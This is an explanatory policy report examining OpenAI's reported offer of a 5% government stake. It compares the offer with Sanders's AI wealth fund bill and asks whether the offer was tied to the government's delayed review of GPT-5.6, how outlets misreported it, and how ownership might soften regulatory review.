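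The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI. Its definition of an AI company includes developers of the largest models, makers of AI chips, operators of AI data centres and advanced robotics firms. A company with other large businesses, such as Google, would have to separate its AI business first. To prevent dilution, a company that issued more shares would owe the fund enough to keep the government at 50%. How OpenAI's plan would handle dilution is an open question.

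Sanders also specified how the government would exercise control. Seven commissioners would vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists provided by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would put representatives on company boards to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even where this hurt profits. The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, objected in *An End to AI Competition* that government directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products.

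The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. A 5% annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. However, the bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year. Congress would still have to pass a law to spend the money, and could put it towards health care, education or housing instead of cheques.

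The $1,000 would also be hard to pay because the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares. The cash would have to come from dividends, but the large technology companies pay out far less than 5% of their market value each year, and OpenAI is still losing money. Like Altman's fund, but on a much larger scale, Sanders's would hold valuable shares and have little cash to distribute.

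The projection also helps show how much of the gap between the two plans comes from the percentage. If half of the covered companies is worth $7 trillion, 5% is worth $700 billion, or about $2,000 per person. At a 4% payout, each American would get about $82 a year. Altman's plan would probably produce less, because he was talking about the leading AI developers and Sanders's bill also covers chipmakers.

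Altman's plan was voluntary, unlike Sanders's. Trump was also discussing voluntary stakes, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, though he said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on the economics. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted, but it made 5% look modest. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, made the same comparison and predicted that the government would eventually nationalise the leading AI companies whichever plan came first.

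### Would Congress have to approve it?

The plan would probably need an act of Congress. The FT reported that it might, and Axios described this as likely. The government acquired its stake in the chipmaker Intel with money Congress had already provided for the semiconductor industry, and no such programme exists for AI labs.

A gift of shares costs the government nothing, so officials might find a way to accept one under existing law. Running the fund would be harder. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law passed by Congress, so the president could not start paying a national dividend on his own. Putting AI shares into Trump Accounts would require changing what those accounts can hold.

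The courts might also limit what officials could do alone. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby describe a lawsuit challenging the Intel stake on the grounds that the president needs Congress's permission to make the government part-owner of a public company. They also mention a House bill that would give the executive branch a legal framework for equity investments. Patterson expected Congress to do little before year's end, because members would be away in August and then campaigning for the midterms.

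Votes would be hard to find in either party. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Republican senator Mike Rounds said he did not want the government tied to one or two companies when a better one might come along. Altman's plan partly addresses this concern because the fund would own part of every leading lab, although it might leave out a start-up founded later. Republican Josh Hawley opposed "big government owning Big Tech" but was more favourable to a sovereign wealth fund. Republican Cynthia Lummis told Mueller the idea was a "head-scratcher". Among Democrats, Brian Schatz liked the idea and Tim Kaine was open to it but sceptical.

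The White House had not proposed a plan that Congress could vote on. As of July, it had released no details of any government stake in AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

### The foundation's control of OpenAI

OpenAI's unusual structure creates a second obstacle. In October 2025 the company completed an agreement with regulators that left the board of its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in charge of the for-profit business, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation has the right to appoint the for-profit company's directors, so it doesn't need a majority of the shares to decide who runs OpenAI.

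If the government took a 5% stake without special rights, OpenAI's foundation would own slightly less of the company but would still choose its board. If the government also wanted a board seat or a veto over important decisions, OpenAI might have to reopen the terms it had agreed with regulators.

OpenAI's for-profit arm is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This may make it easier for them to justify giving away $42.6 billion. They would still have to explain the decision to investors who paid for their shares and might prefer that OpenAI help the public in a cheaper way.

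### Would other companies join?

None of the other companies named in the FT report had agreed to the plan. Google and Meta are ordinary listed companies without a public purpose in their charters, so their directors would find a gift of 5% harder to defend. A voluntary plan also gives each company a reason to let the others donate, since it could keep its own shares and still benefit if a rival's gift made the public like AI better.

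Other AI companies had shown little interest in June, when Trump told reporters he would discuss public stakes with "all the big" AI firms. Four people familiar with the matter told the Washington Examiner that he had surprised some of the leading companies and that certain firms had taken no part in such talks (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026). Anthropic had not had "any conversations around equity", according to a person familiar with its contacts with the government. Elon Musk's xAI declined to comment.

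Meta's Joel Kaplan suggested that the company was focused on investing in AI-enabled technology rather than on ways to distribute AI wealth, according to a Politico article that usnewsrss reposted as *Meta not focused on Trump's idea for government ownership of AI* (2026). Microsoft's executives were also unenthusiastic, Mueller reported. Microsoft had reason to be wary because it would lose part of its OpenAI holding and might also have to give up some of its own shares.

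Anthropic was more sympathetic to the aim. Sanders's bill names it among the industry supporters of an AI wealth fund, and Axios wrote that it had backed policies similar to OpenAI's. But neither that support nor Anthropic's own proposals commit it to giving the government 5% of its shares now. Those proposals depend on how many people lose their jobs. At around 5% unemployment, Anthropic would let more people open investment accounts and allow those accounts to hold stakes in AI companies. It raises sovereign wealth funds and equity-sharing only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, and says it is less certain about the right answers in that case.

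Congress could remove the need for consent by making the contribution compulsory, as Sanders wanted. The Congressional Research Service noted that if his bill became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. One AI lobbyist told Mueller that no company, including those that had praised the idea, would make a real effort to bring it about.

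## Did the stake proposal come after the delay?

The 5% figure became public after the delay, but the idea of a government stake is much older. The FT reported the figure on 2 July, six days after the limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June. Altman had first suggested a stake to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. NOTUS, a Washington news site, published that story on 4 June, three weeks before the public heard of any limit on GPT-5.6, so its sources cannot have invented the early date to hide a connection with the delay. It is still unclear whether OpenAI first mentioned 5% before or after 26 June.

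### What happened when

| Date | Government stake | Control of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Altman suggests a stake to Trump | Trump has just scrapped a Biden-era rule on safety tests |
| April 2026 | OpenAI proposes a public wealth fund | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Sanders announces his plan for 50% public ownership | Trump signs the June 2 order |
| First week of June | Altman discusses public ownership with Sanders | Altman's White House meetings cover GPT-5.6 |
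| 4 June | First press report of Altman's pitch | |
| 5 June | Trump talks about public stakes on Air Force One | |
| 6 June | Press report that people have discussed stakes of 1% to 5% | |
| 10 June | Trump says he expects AI companies to agree to "giving back" | |
| 12 June | | Lutnick's export controls lead Anthropic to take its models offline |
| 17 June | Press report that Bessent and Lutnick have discussed how to structure stakes | |
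| 18 June | Sanders introduces his bill | |
| 24 June | | Altman tells staff about the government's request and speaks to Lutnick |
| 26 June | | OpenAI begins the limited preview |
| 30 June | | Lutnick lifts the controls on Anthropic |
| 1 July | | Altman proposes a US-led international forum on AI standards |
| 2 July | The FT report gives 5% as OpenAI's suggestion | Officials are still considering a wider release of GPT-5.6 |
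| 7 July | | OpenAI gets a green light for a broad launch |
| 9 July | Altman says in a television interview that the stake reports contain inaccuracies | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### When did Altman first suggest a stake?

Two of NOTUS's three anonymous sources said that Altman had discussed a government stake with senior officials periodically since Trump's second term began. They said he first put the idea to Trump in early 2025 and had returned to it with officials "in recent weeks". When NOTUS asked OpenAI for comment, a spokeswoman pointed to the company's April paper. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times then confirmed that Altman had been pitching a stake in private.

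Other outlets are less exact about the date. CNBC's story of 5 June gave only the year, 2025, although Tom's Hardware later attributed the date "early 2025" to CNBC. Semafor wrote only that Altman made the offer "last year".

The Next Web has given two dates for when Altman first floated the idea. In June, it repeated NOTUS's date in *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. On 2 July, it wrote that he first floated the idea "early this year", which would mean 2026. But it also wrote in the same article that the deal had been under discussion for more than a year, so the 2026 date is probably a mistake.

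The early 2025 date depends mostly on NOTUS's two sources, because later reporters could have drawn on its story. Even if Altman first approached the administration at the start of 2026, that was still months before the delay.

In early 2025 OpenAI faced no government review. Roytburg and Nolan recall that Trump, on his first day in office, had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government. Altman could not have been trying to speed up a review, though he may have wanted official goodwill for other reasons.

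### How much of the plan was public before the delay?

Altman asked to see Sanders in the first week of June, just after the senator announced his plan for 50% public ownership. They talked for nearly an hour. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership*, report that Altman said he also wanted the public to have equity in AI companies. He could not support 50% but wanted to work with Sanders to promote the general idea.

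On Friday 5 June, Trump talked about the idea with reporters on Air Force One. He called it almost "a partnership with the American public" and said "It would be a beautiful thing". That morning Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned publicly against nationalising AI.

Multiple sources told the Washington Examiner that they believed Altman had given Trump the idea. One source guessed that Trump had talked to a single person and exaggerated that into a discussion with the whole industry.

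The percentage appeared in print the next day. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* reported that industry supporters of a public fund wanted to give up much less than Sanders was asking for, and that "1-5% stakes have been kicked around". Fortune (2026) gave the same range on 9 June, citing industry sources.

The Financial Times had also described much of the plan by then, in an article that Awesome Capital's *Altman Pushes Plan For Backdoor Gov Backstop* (2026) reposted with hostile commentary. The newspaper's industry sources thought companies would most likely volunteer small amounts of equity, with OpenAI taking the lead. The shares would go into a fund similar to Alaska's.

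The FT report of 2 July added that OpenAI itself had suggested 5%, and that every leading American lab would give the same percentage. The 5% figure had already been in print for nearly four weeks as the top of a range. The Decoder wrote that the talks had put concrete numbers to OpenAI's idea for the first time, which may be true of OpenAI's own proposals.

### Did OpenAI make the offer because of the delay?

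OpenAI probably did not come up with the offer in response to the late-June limits on GPT-5.6, because the first signs of it date from more than a year earlier.

If the offer was meant to end the delay, one would also expect OpenAI to propose something it could deliver quickly, because Altman thought the delay would last only a couple of weeks. The plan in the FT report depended on rival companies and probably on an act of Congress. If OpenAI wanted its model released by mid-July, it had little to gain from promising shares that might take years to hand over, unless it thought the promise alone would win goodwill. No published account of either set of talks describes OpenAI trading a stake for the model's release.

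It is harder to dismiss the possibility that OpenAI revived an old idea, or made it more attractive, after learning of the limits. The figure in the FT report was at the top of the range discussed in early June. The form of ownership may have changed too. In June, a person familiar with OpenAI's plans told the FT that individual members of the public would own the shares, unlike the government's direct stake in Intel. The July article described a stake for the government, in a vehicle modelled on Alaska's state-owned fund. Officials would presumably value shares they controlled more than shares owned by millions of individuals.

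Neither detail is strong evidence. Nobody has reported that OpenAI ever suggested less than 5%, and the June article also mentioned a fund like a sovereign wealth fund, so the difference may just be wording. *FT: OpenAI bietet Trump-Regierung 5-Prozent-Beteiligung an* (2026), a German blog post, quotes a July sentence from the Financial Times saying that OpenAI wanted to "clear political obstacles", but the phrase could refer to the GPT-5.6 review, public anger about jobs, or both.

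OpenAI could also have brought up the stake before the delay in the hope of avoiding one. According to Axios, it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since about late May and knew it might have to stagger the release. Altman renewed his talks about a stake at around the same time. The order of events doesn't rule out this motive, because an offer meant to prevent a delay would come before it. The motive could explain why Altman returned to the idea in the spring of 2026, but not why he first had it.

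Officials might instead have pressured OpenAI. On 17 June, nine days before the limited preview, Mueller speculated that if Trump chose "the stick over the carrot", the controls on Anthropic could become a step towards public ownership. She also thought the controls would make any meeting about stakes more tense. There is no report of an official asking OpenAI for shares in return for letting it release GPT-5.6.

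### Did the delay turn an old idea into news?

If the delay had made the stake newsworthy, there should have been little coverage of it before late June and a burst afterwards. In fact, journalists covered it throughout the month:

- On 10 June Trump told reporters he would soon meet "the top 12 or 15 executives" about giving something back to the public, according to Reuters' *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'* (2026).
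- A week later, Mueller reported that the meeting had still not happened but that Bessent and Lutnick had discussed what to do with any shares.
- Vice President JD Vance said in a podcast that Trump was receptive to partial stakes in large AI companies, according to Digital Today, which cites a report of 21 June.
- By 25 June the Miami Herald was carrying a Reuters article on government stakes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

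The Financial Times had covered Altman's pitch in early June, so it did not need the delay to draw its attention to the story.

The delay had more effect on how journalists presented the 5% figure. A Reuters story, carried by GMA News as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports*, described the GPT-5.6 delay in its fourth paragraph but did not say that either the delay or the offer had caused the other. It also said Reuters could not immediately verify the FT report. Axios reported the same day that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Readers who had missed the June coverage learned of the stake and the delay together, and could easily assume that OpenAI had only just thought of the offer.

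The delay may have prompted the FT's two sources to speak, but they could have had other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock market listings in June, and investors would want to know about a plan to give away 5% of either company. Altman was also campaigning on AI policy that week, proposing the international forum on 1 July and writing in the FT that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

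The sources may have supported the stake and wanted to build on that publicity, or opposed it and wanted to embarrass OpenAI during the review. They are anonymous and have not explained why they came forward, so probably nobody outside the Financial Times knows their motive.

### Separate talks with the same officials

The evidence best fits two separate sets of talks that involved some of the same people, since each had its own causes and pace. The stake talks began with Altman's pitch in 2025 and gained attention when Sanders and Trump took up the idea. The controls on new models grew out of the alarm over Mythos in April and the June 2 order. OpenAI and the government settled the release of GPT-5.6 within about two weeks, while the stake talks had gone on for more than a year without agreement on terms.

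Bessent and Lutnick both took part in the GPT-5.6 review, and the FT report named them among the people with whom Altman had discussed the stake. Bessent had also weighed in heavily on the June 2 order, according to Mueller.

The best evidence for a link is Altman's trip to Washington in early June. He discussed GPT-5.6 at the White House and promoted public ownership of AI companies on Capitol Hill. He also met Michael Kratsios, according to Cappelletti and Kim. Kratsios heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of the two offices that later asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. NOTUS reported that week that Altman had also recently been discussing the stake with senior officials, so he was raising both subjects with the administration at around the same time.

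This gave Altman and the officials an opportunity to connect the two matters, but there is no evidence that they did. None of the reports places both subjects in the same meeting. The Financial Times reported that week, citing media reports, that Altman did not discuss the stake proposals with Trump during the visit. A photograph in Roytburg and Nolan's article shows Altman with Trump again at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, but there is no public account of what they talked about.

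The two matters also involved only some of the same officials. Cairncross, whose office was one of the two that requested limits on GPT-5.6, is not on the FT's list of people Altman discussed the stake with. If Altman wanted to use the stake to lift the restrictions, Cairncross would have been an obvious person to approach. But Lutnick, who reportedly warned Altman on 24 June to get more agencies' approval, is on the list.

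Even if nobody proposed a trade, the talks about the stake and GPT-5.6 may have influenced each other. Lutnick was unlikely to have forgotten the possible stake when he spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6, and Altman knew that Lutnick had a say in both. Outsiders would struggle to distinguish an unspoken connection from two unrelated conversations.

It would help to know when OpenAI first suggested the 5% figure. If it did so before mid-June, it could not have been reacting to the limits on GPT-5.6. If it did so after 24 June, the case for a link would be stronger, although OpenAI might instead have settled on a number after weeks of public discussion about stakes of 1% to 5%.

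### What Altman said about the reports

Julia Boorstin of CNBC asked Altman about the stake on 9 July, the day of the general release. She referred to reports that he had proposed a 5% government stake and described this as part of a push for a broader regulatory framework. Altman replied, "A lot of inaccuracies there, but I probably shouldn't get into it." He did not say what was inaccurate, so he could have been objecting to the percentage, to the claim that he had proposed a stake, or to the connection with regulation.

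Boorstin then asked Altman what the suggested stake meant for his relationship with the government and its regulators. Altman said he saw "no connection" between "the right regulatory approach" and any equity that OpenAI or other companies might put into "a sort of sovereign wealth fund", and called the two "completely separate".

Altman's answer was about how AI policy should work. He did not say whether the stake had come up in his conversations with Lutnick and Bessent about GPT-5.6, and Boorstin did not ask. Altman also did not deny having discussed a stake with the government. He mentioned other companies' equity, so what he described was close to the shared fund in the FT report.

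His denial of a connection is weak evidence, because he would probably have denied one whether or not he offered the shares in the hope of a faster release. Admitting that motive would have embarrassed both OpenAI and the officials who reviewed the model.

US securities rules restrict what a company can say about its shares before they are listed, so his refusal to specify the inaccuracies doesn't suggest that he had something to hide.

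One of the industry sources who told the Washington Examiner in June that the idea probably came from OpenAI added "we don't endorse the business model", so the source apparently spoke for another company. The source may have been right about where Trump got the idea, but a competitor would benefit if people saw OpenAI as seeking government protection.

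## Was Altman seeking money from the Trump administration?

Under the reported terms, OpenAI would have given the government the stake for free, so the deal would not have raised any money. The claim that Altman wanted the administration's financial support comes from an Italian paraphrase that changed the meaning of the FT report. But OpenAI did ask Washington for other kinds of financial help in 2025, and a government that owned part of the company might be more willing to provide it.

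### What the Financial Times wrote

Agenzia Italia (AGI) wrote on 2 July, the same day as the Financial Times report, that Altman was trying to overcome political obstacles and obtain "sostegno finanziario", or financial support, from the Trump administration. AGI credited the FT and its two sources and cited none of its own. It added that OpenAI and the White House had declined to comment.

A German blog post, *FT*, reproduces the original English sentence, in which OpenAI "seeks to clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in from the Trump administration". "Buy-in" can mean paying to take part in something, but in business it more often means that people commit to a plan, usually because they have something to gain. The second meaning fits here, because the same article describes the companies "handing over" their shares. The government would have a stake in OpenAI's success,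 so officials might be less inclined to obstruct the company.

AGI also replaced "by" with "and". In the FT's sentence, OpenAI hopes to clear the obstacles by getting buy-in, while in AGI's version Altman wants to clear the obstacles and also get financial support. This was probably a translation error. AGI made a similar one further down, where it described Sanders's proposal for public ownership of nearly half of each AI company as a "quotazione pubblica", which means a stock market listing.

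Even the original sentence is limited evidence of what Altman wanted, because it gives no source for the motive. The FT did attribute Altman's argument for a public stake and the 5% figure to its two sources, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. Its reporters may have heard about the motive from the same people or inferred it themselves.

### How other outlets repeated the story

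The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore changed the meaning further. The English edition of its article, *OpenAI is discussing the possible sale of a 5 per cent stake*, describes OpenAI as selling the shares. According to a notice on the page, AI translated the article, and the software may have mistranslated the Italian word "cessione", which can mean either a sale or a transfer. A gift would raise no money for OpenAI, whereas a sale at the March valuation would raise $42.6 billion, about three times the $14 billion that its internal documents projected it would lose in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

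English-language outlets also varied in how they described the offer. Axios's headline called the administration OpenAI's potential "latest investor", although investors normally pay for their shares. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Floats Giving Government 5% Share in Company* kept the FT's phrase almost unchanged. Others did not mention money for OpenAI. Al Arabiya's *OpenAI discusses giving US government 5 pct stake* (2026) reported that the company wanted to "smooth relations" with the administration, and Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, wrote that the move could improve relations and head off a public backlash.

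These articles all retell the FT report, so they do not confirm one another. Axios had its own source, who confirmed only that very preliminary talks were taking place. None of the articles contains independent evidence that Altman asked for money.

OpenAI would have received no grant in return for the stake. Readers could easily have assumed that money was involved, because companies such as Intel had given up shares in return for federal grants, according to a Reuters article on CTV News.

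### Which political obstacles could a stake remove?

AGI's article describes a difficult climate for AI companies in Washington. The government had held back new models developed by OpenAI and Anthropic. The public and politicians were worried about huge data centres, jobs and cybersecurity, and some Republicans and Trump advisers wanted much stricter regulation. Both companies were also preparing to list on the stock market, though OpenAI might not do so until 2027.

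A federal stake could most plausibly help OpenAI with the limits on model releases, because the administration that would receive the shares also decided how to review the models. But the shares would not make a model safer, so officials worried about cyberattacks would have the same reasons to be cautious.

The offer would help less with data centres. Federal officials can speed up environmental reviews and power lines, and OpenAI had asked them to do both in October 2025. But states and local communities also have a say, and people who object to a data centre near their homes would get little from a national fund. People who lose their jobs would also get little, since the payments would be so small.

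OpenAI also faced an investigation by 42 state attorneys general, which a federal stake could do little about. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led a subpoena that reached the company on 12 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The subpoena demanded documents on subjects including OpenAI's advertising, its handling of health data and its treatment of children. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

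State attorneys general do not work for the president and can enforce their own states' laws whoever owns OpenAI. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* reports that Florida had already sued the company and Altman in early June over risks to children. Congress could override some state laws, but a gift of shares would not make it do so.

The effect on the stock market listing is harder to predict. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that a government stake before the listing could ease investors' worries about US regulation. He also expected other countries to demand similar arrangements in return for access to their markets. If five of them also obtained 5% each, governments would own 30% of OpenAI. He thought business customers in Europe and Asia might also question whether a company partly owned by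 Washington was neutral and could be trusted with their data.

### The 2025 dispute over a federal "backstop"

OpenAI's dealings with Washington the previous autumn make the money claim more believable than AGI's wording does. On 27 October 2025 Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, whose White House office later asked the company to limit GPT-5.6. He asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. The credit was worth 35% of a company's spending, so it could have made OpenAI's expansion much cheaper. Lehane also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment.

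Nine days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further, suggesting in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centres. A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. Lenders charge less when the government provides one, because taxpayers carry part of the risk. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar answered "Exactly", according to a letter to Altman from the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

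Friar retracted the remark the same day, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point". The next day, 6 November, Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major AI developers and "If one fails, others will take its place". Both statements appear in a news report that aggregoctt reposted as *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*.

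Altman followed within hours, according to Tom's Hardware (2025), writing on X, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" (CIOL, 2025). He argued that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, and wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He did support some public spending, saying the government could build and own computing power for its own use. OpenAI had also discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he distinguished from guarantees for private data centres.

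Altman's denial clearly covered guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. But it did not rule out the tax credit that Lehane had requested ten days earlier, and OpenAI could also benefit from loans or guarantees available to the whole industry. Warren pointed this out in January. In an earlier letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she had suggested that OpenAI might be following "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself with the federal government" and the wider economy, so that officials would have to rescue it.

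The letters are good evidence that OpenAI wanted public money to support the AI build-out, but weaker evidence that it offered the stake to get that money. OpenAI asked for tax credits and loans openly, through programmes that could pay out, and no report describes it offering shares in exchange.

A stake could still make such help easier to get. Warren asked Altman whether OpenAI would share any financial gains from government support with the public. If the public already owned 5% of the company, a politician who favoured a tax credit for data centres could say that the public would share in the gains. This is probably the most realistic way the gift could bring OpenAI money, although there is no sign that Altman planned it.

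### Would a part-owner government rescue OpenAI?

Several commentators suspected that OpenAI wanted protection more than cash. In his podcast with Rebecca Patterson, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that OpenAI was in poor financial shape and that a government stake would signal to investors that Washington was on Altman's side. Investors would then expect the government to help OpenAI win contracts and stay afloat, which would make its shares easier to sell. Patterson and Mallaby discussed Intel as a precedent. After the government bought a stake in the company, Lutnick reportedly called other technology leaders, including Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel for their chips.

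Patterson was not convinced that OpenAI needed this help, since it had plenty of access to capital. OpenAI had raised money at an $852 billion valuation in March, but it had also committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Warren estimated that its revenue could fall up to $300 billion short of those commitments. Her rough estimate leaves out revenue before 2028 and anything OpenAI might raise from investors, but it also leaves out wages and other costs.

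Projections of OpenAI's losses vary widely too. Fortune cites internal documents that project $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029, while Warren cites a projection that the company would burn more than $140 billion in cash between 2024 and 2029. Under either projection, OpenAI would depend on investors for years, and an apparent promise of government support could be valuable.

The idea that owning shares would lead the government to rescue OpenAI is less convincing. With a 5% stake, the government would need to save at least $20 of OpenAI's value for every dollar it spent to break even on its shares. If a rescue were that good a bargain, the private investors who would own most of the rest would have a much stronger reason to pay for it themselves.

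The shared fund that Altman proposed would weaken the motive further. It would also own part of Anthropic, Google and Meta, which would gain some of OpenAI's customers if OpenAI failed. The fund might give the government a reason to protect the AI industry as a whole, but much less reason to save OpenAI.

The number of voters who held the shares could matter more than what the shares were worth. If millions of families held AI shares in their children's Trump Accounts, a president might want to prevent a crash even at a high cost to the Treasury. A column in Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, warned that Americans would end up backing another technology bubble that was "too big to fail".

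The government has also rescued companies in which it owned nothing. Patterson recalled that it ended up with about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis because it had stepped in to prevent wider damage. According to Warren, OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. If OpenAI's failure threatened to bring down those partners and their lenders, the government would have a reason to act whether or not it owned 5% of the company.

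### Sharing the gains from AI

OpenAI says it wants to share the profits from AI with the public, and Altman's long campaign for the idea suggests he was serious. But some investors told Axios that the proposal looked like a publicity stunt at a time when AI was threatening people's jobs, and one who had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

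These explanations are compatible. Public anger about jobs was one of the political obstacles OpenAI faced, so sharing the profits could help both the public and the company.

Critics also asked why the public needed shares. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." in a post quoted by Axios. A profits tax would raise nothing while OpenAI was losing money, but a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, could raise cash immediately, unlike the shares. A token tax would also give officials less personal or political interest in OpenAI's share price than owning shares would, and so less of the "buy-in" the FT described.

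### Altman's proposal for a standards forum

On 1 July, the day before the FT report, Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in an opinion article in the same newspaper. The forum would set standards for AI and provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. It would make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Its members would include government representatives and independent experts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman wrote that the forum could restrain the labs when commercial pressure pushed them into an unsafe race.

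His models included aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. Inspectors can visit an aircraft factory or a uranium enrichment plant and see much of what they need to check. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell what a company is training inside a data centre, and SiliconANGLE called enforcement the main open question. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the companies' proposal only with changes, including a role for civil society and standards that countries could enforce.

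Axios speculated that the forum might let the government invest in OpenAI without regulating it so heavily, but Altman told CNBC a week later that regulation and the stake were separate matters. He had also been promoting the forum before the limits on GPT-5.6 became public. He was the first chief executive to speak at a lunch with world leaders at the G7 summit on 17 June, and Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) credits him with the idea discussed there.

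OpenAI would gain from such a forum without receiving any public money. With common standards, it would know in advance what to test and what counted as safe enough, and its rivals would have to meet the same standards.

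## Would owning shares change how the government reviews AI models?

A 5% stake would give the government a financial reason to approve OpenAI's models quickly, but the sums are small for a government. The political reason is stronger, because a president can claim credit when the government's shares go up. No leading AI lab had given the government shares by July 2026, so the best evidence comes from deals with the chipmakers Intel, Nvidia and AMD.

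### How a shareholder could become a softer reviewer

If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, officials would have a reason to approve a doubtful model, because delaying it could reduce the value of the government's shares. For example, government testers might find a weakness in a new model that may or may not help criminals. Delaying the release would cost OpenAI sales and give competitors time to catch up, and investors might decide the company was worth less. A government without shares could ask for extra testing without bearing any of that loss.

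Axios wrote on the day of the FT report that a stake would give the government "a vested interest" in decisions about limiting OpenAI's releases. Senator Warren worries that a stake would encourage officials to regulate safety less strictly, according to Quartz. Mallaby said in his podcast with Patterson that a government might help a company it partly owned even when this harmed national security.

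If a delay cut OpenAI's $852 billion value by 1%, a 5% stake would lose about $426 million. The government borrows that much about every two hours, based on Quartz's figure of $2 trillion for the annual federal deficit. If the shares were in investment accounts for the country's 73 million children, each child would lose about $6.

The 1% is only an illustration. A two-week delay might cost OpenAI much less, because many customers who could not buy GPT-5.6 on 26 June could still buy it on 9 July. A long ban could cost far more, and if it cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, the government would lose $8.5 billion. The government would therefore have the most money at stake when officials were considering their most drastic decisions.

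### Would officials care about the share price?

The officials reviewing a model would not lose any of this money themselves, and their departments might not notice the loss. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that federal budget rules treat buying shares as spending and provide little way to record their later value. No budget document shows the rise in the value of the government's Intel stake. A fall in OpenAI's value would not force anyone to cut a programme.

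Trump cares about share prices anyway. On 2 July, the day of the FT report, he said of the Intel stake, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months" (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). He overstated the gain, which peaked at about $52 billion on 22 June, when Intel closed at a record price and the stake was worth about $61 billion, including the $8.9 billion the government had put in. The gain was only on paper, but it let Trump present himself as a successful investor. He had said in early June that he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios.

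A president would also get the blame if hackers used a model that his officials had approved too quickly. That gives officials a reason to be careful whether or not the government owns shares. A stake is most likely to affect cases in which the danger is uncertain but a delay would clearly hurt the company.

Governments have often regulated companies they partly owned. The blogger scenarica argues in *The Shareholder's Brake* that this mostly worked because a bank's owner and its regulator both want the bank to be healthy. With AI, the regulator may want to hold back the product that the owner wants to sell. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since banks can also make money for years by taking risks that a regulator should stop. But with AI, an owner who watches only the share price would also pay too little attention to safety. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital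 and its patients suffer most of the harm, and OpenAI's share price might hardly move.

### How the government got its Intel shares

Under President Biden, the government promised Intel up to $11 billion in grants from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The Trump administration stopped the payments in March 2025 to seek new terms, when Intel had received only about $2.2 billion, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). In August, Trump called for Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to step down over his connections with China. Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August to defend himself. Trump later said that he asked for 10% of the company at that meeting and that Tan agreed to consider it.

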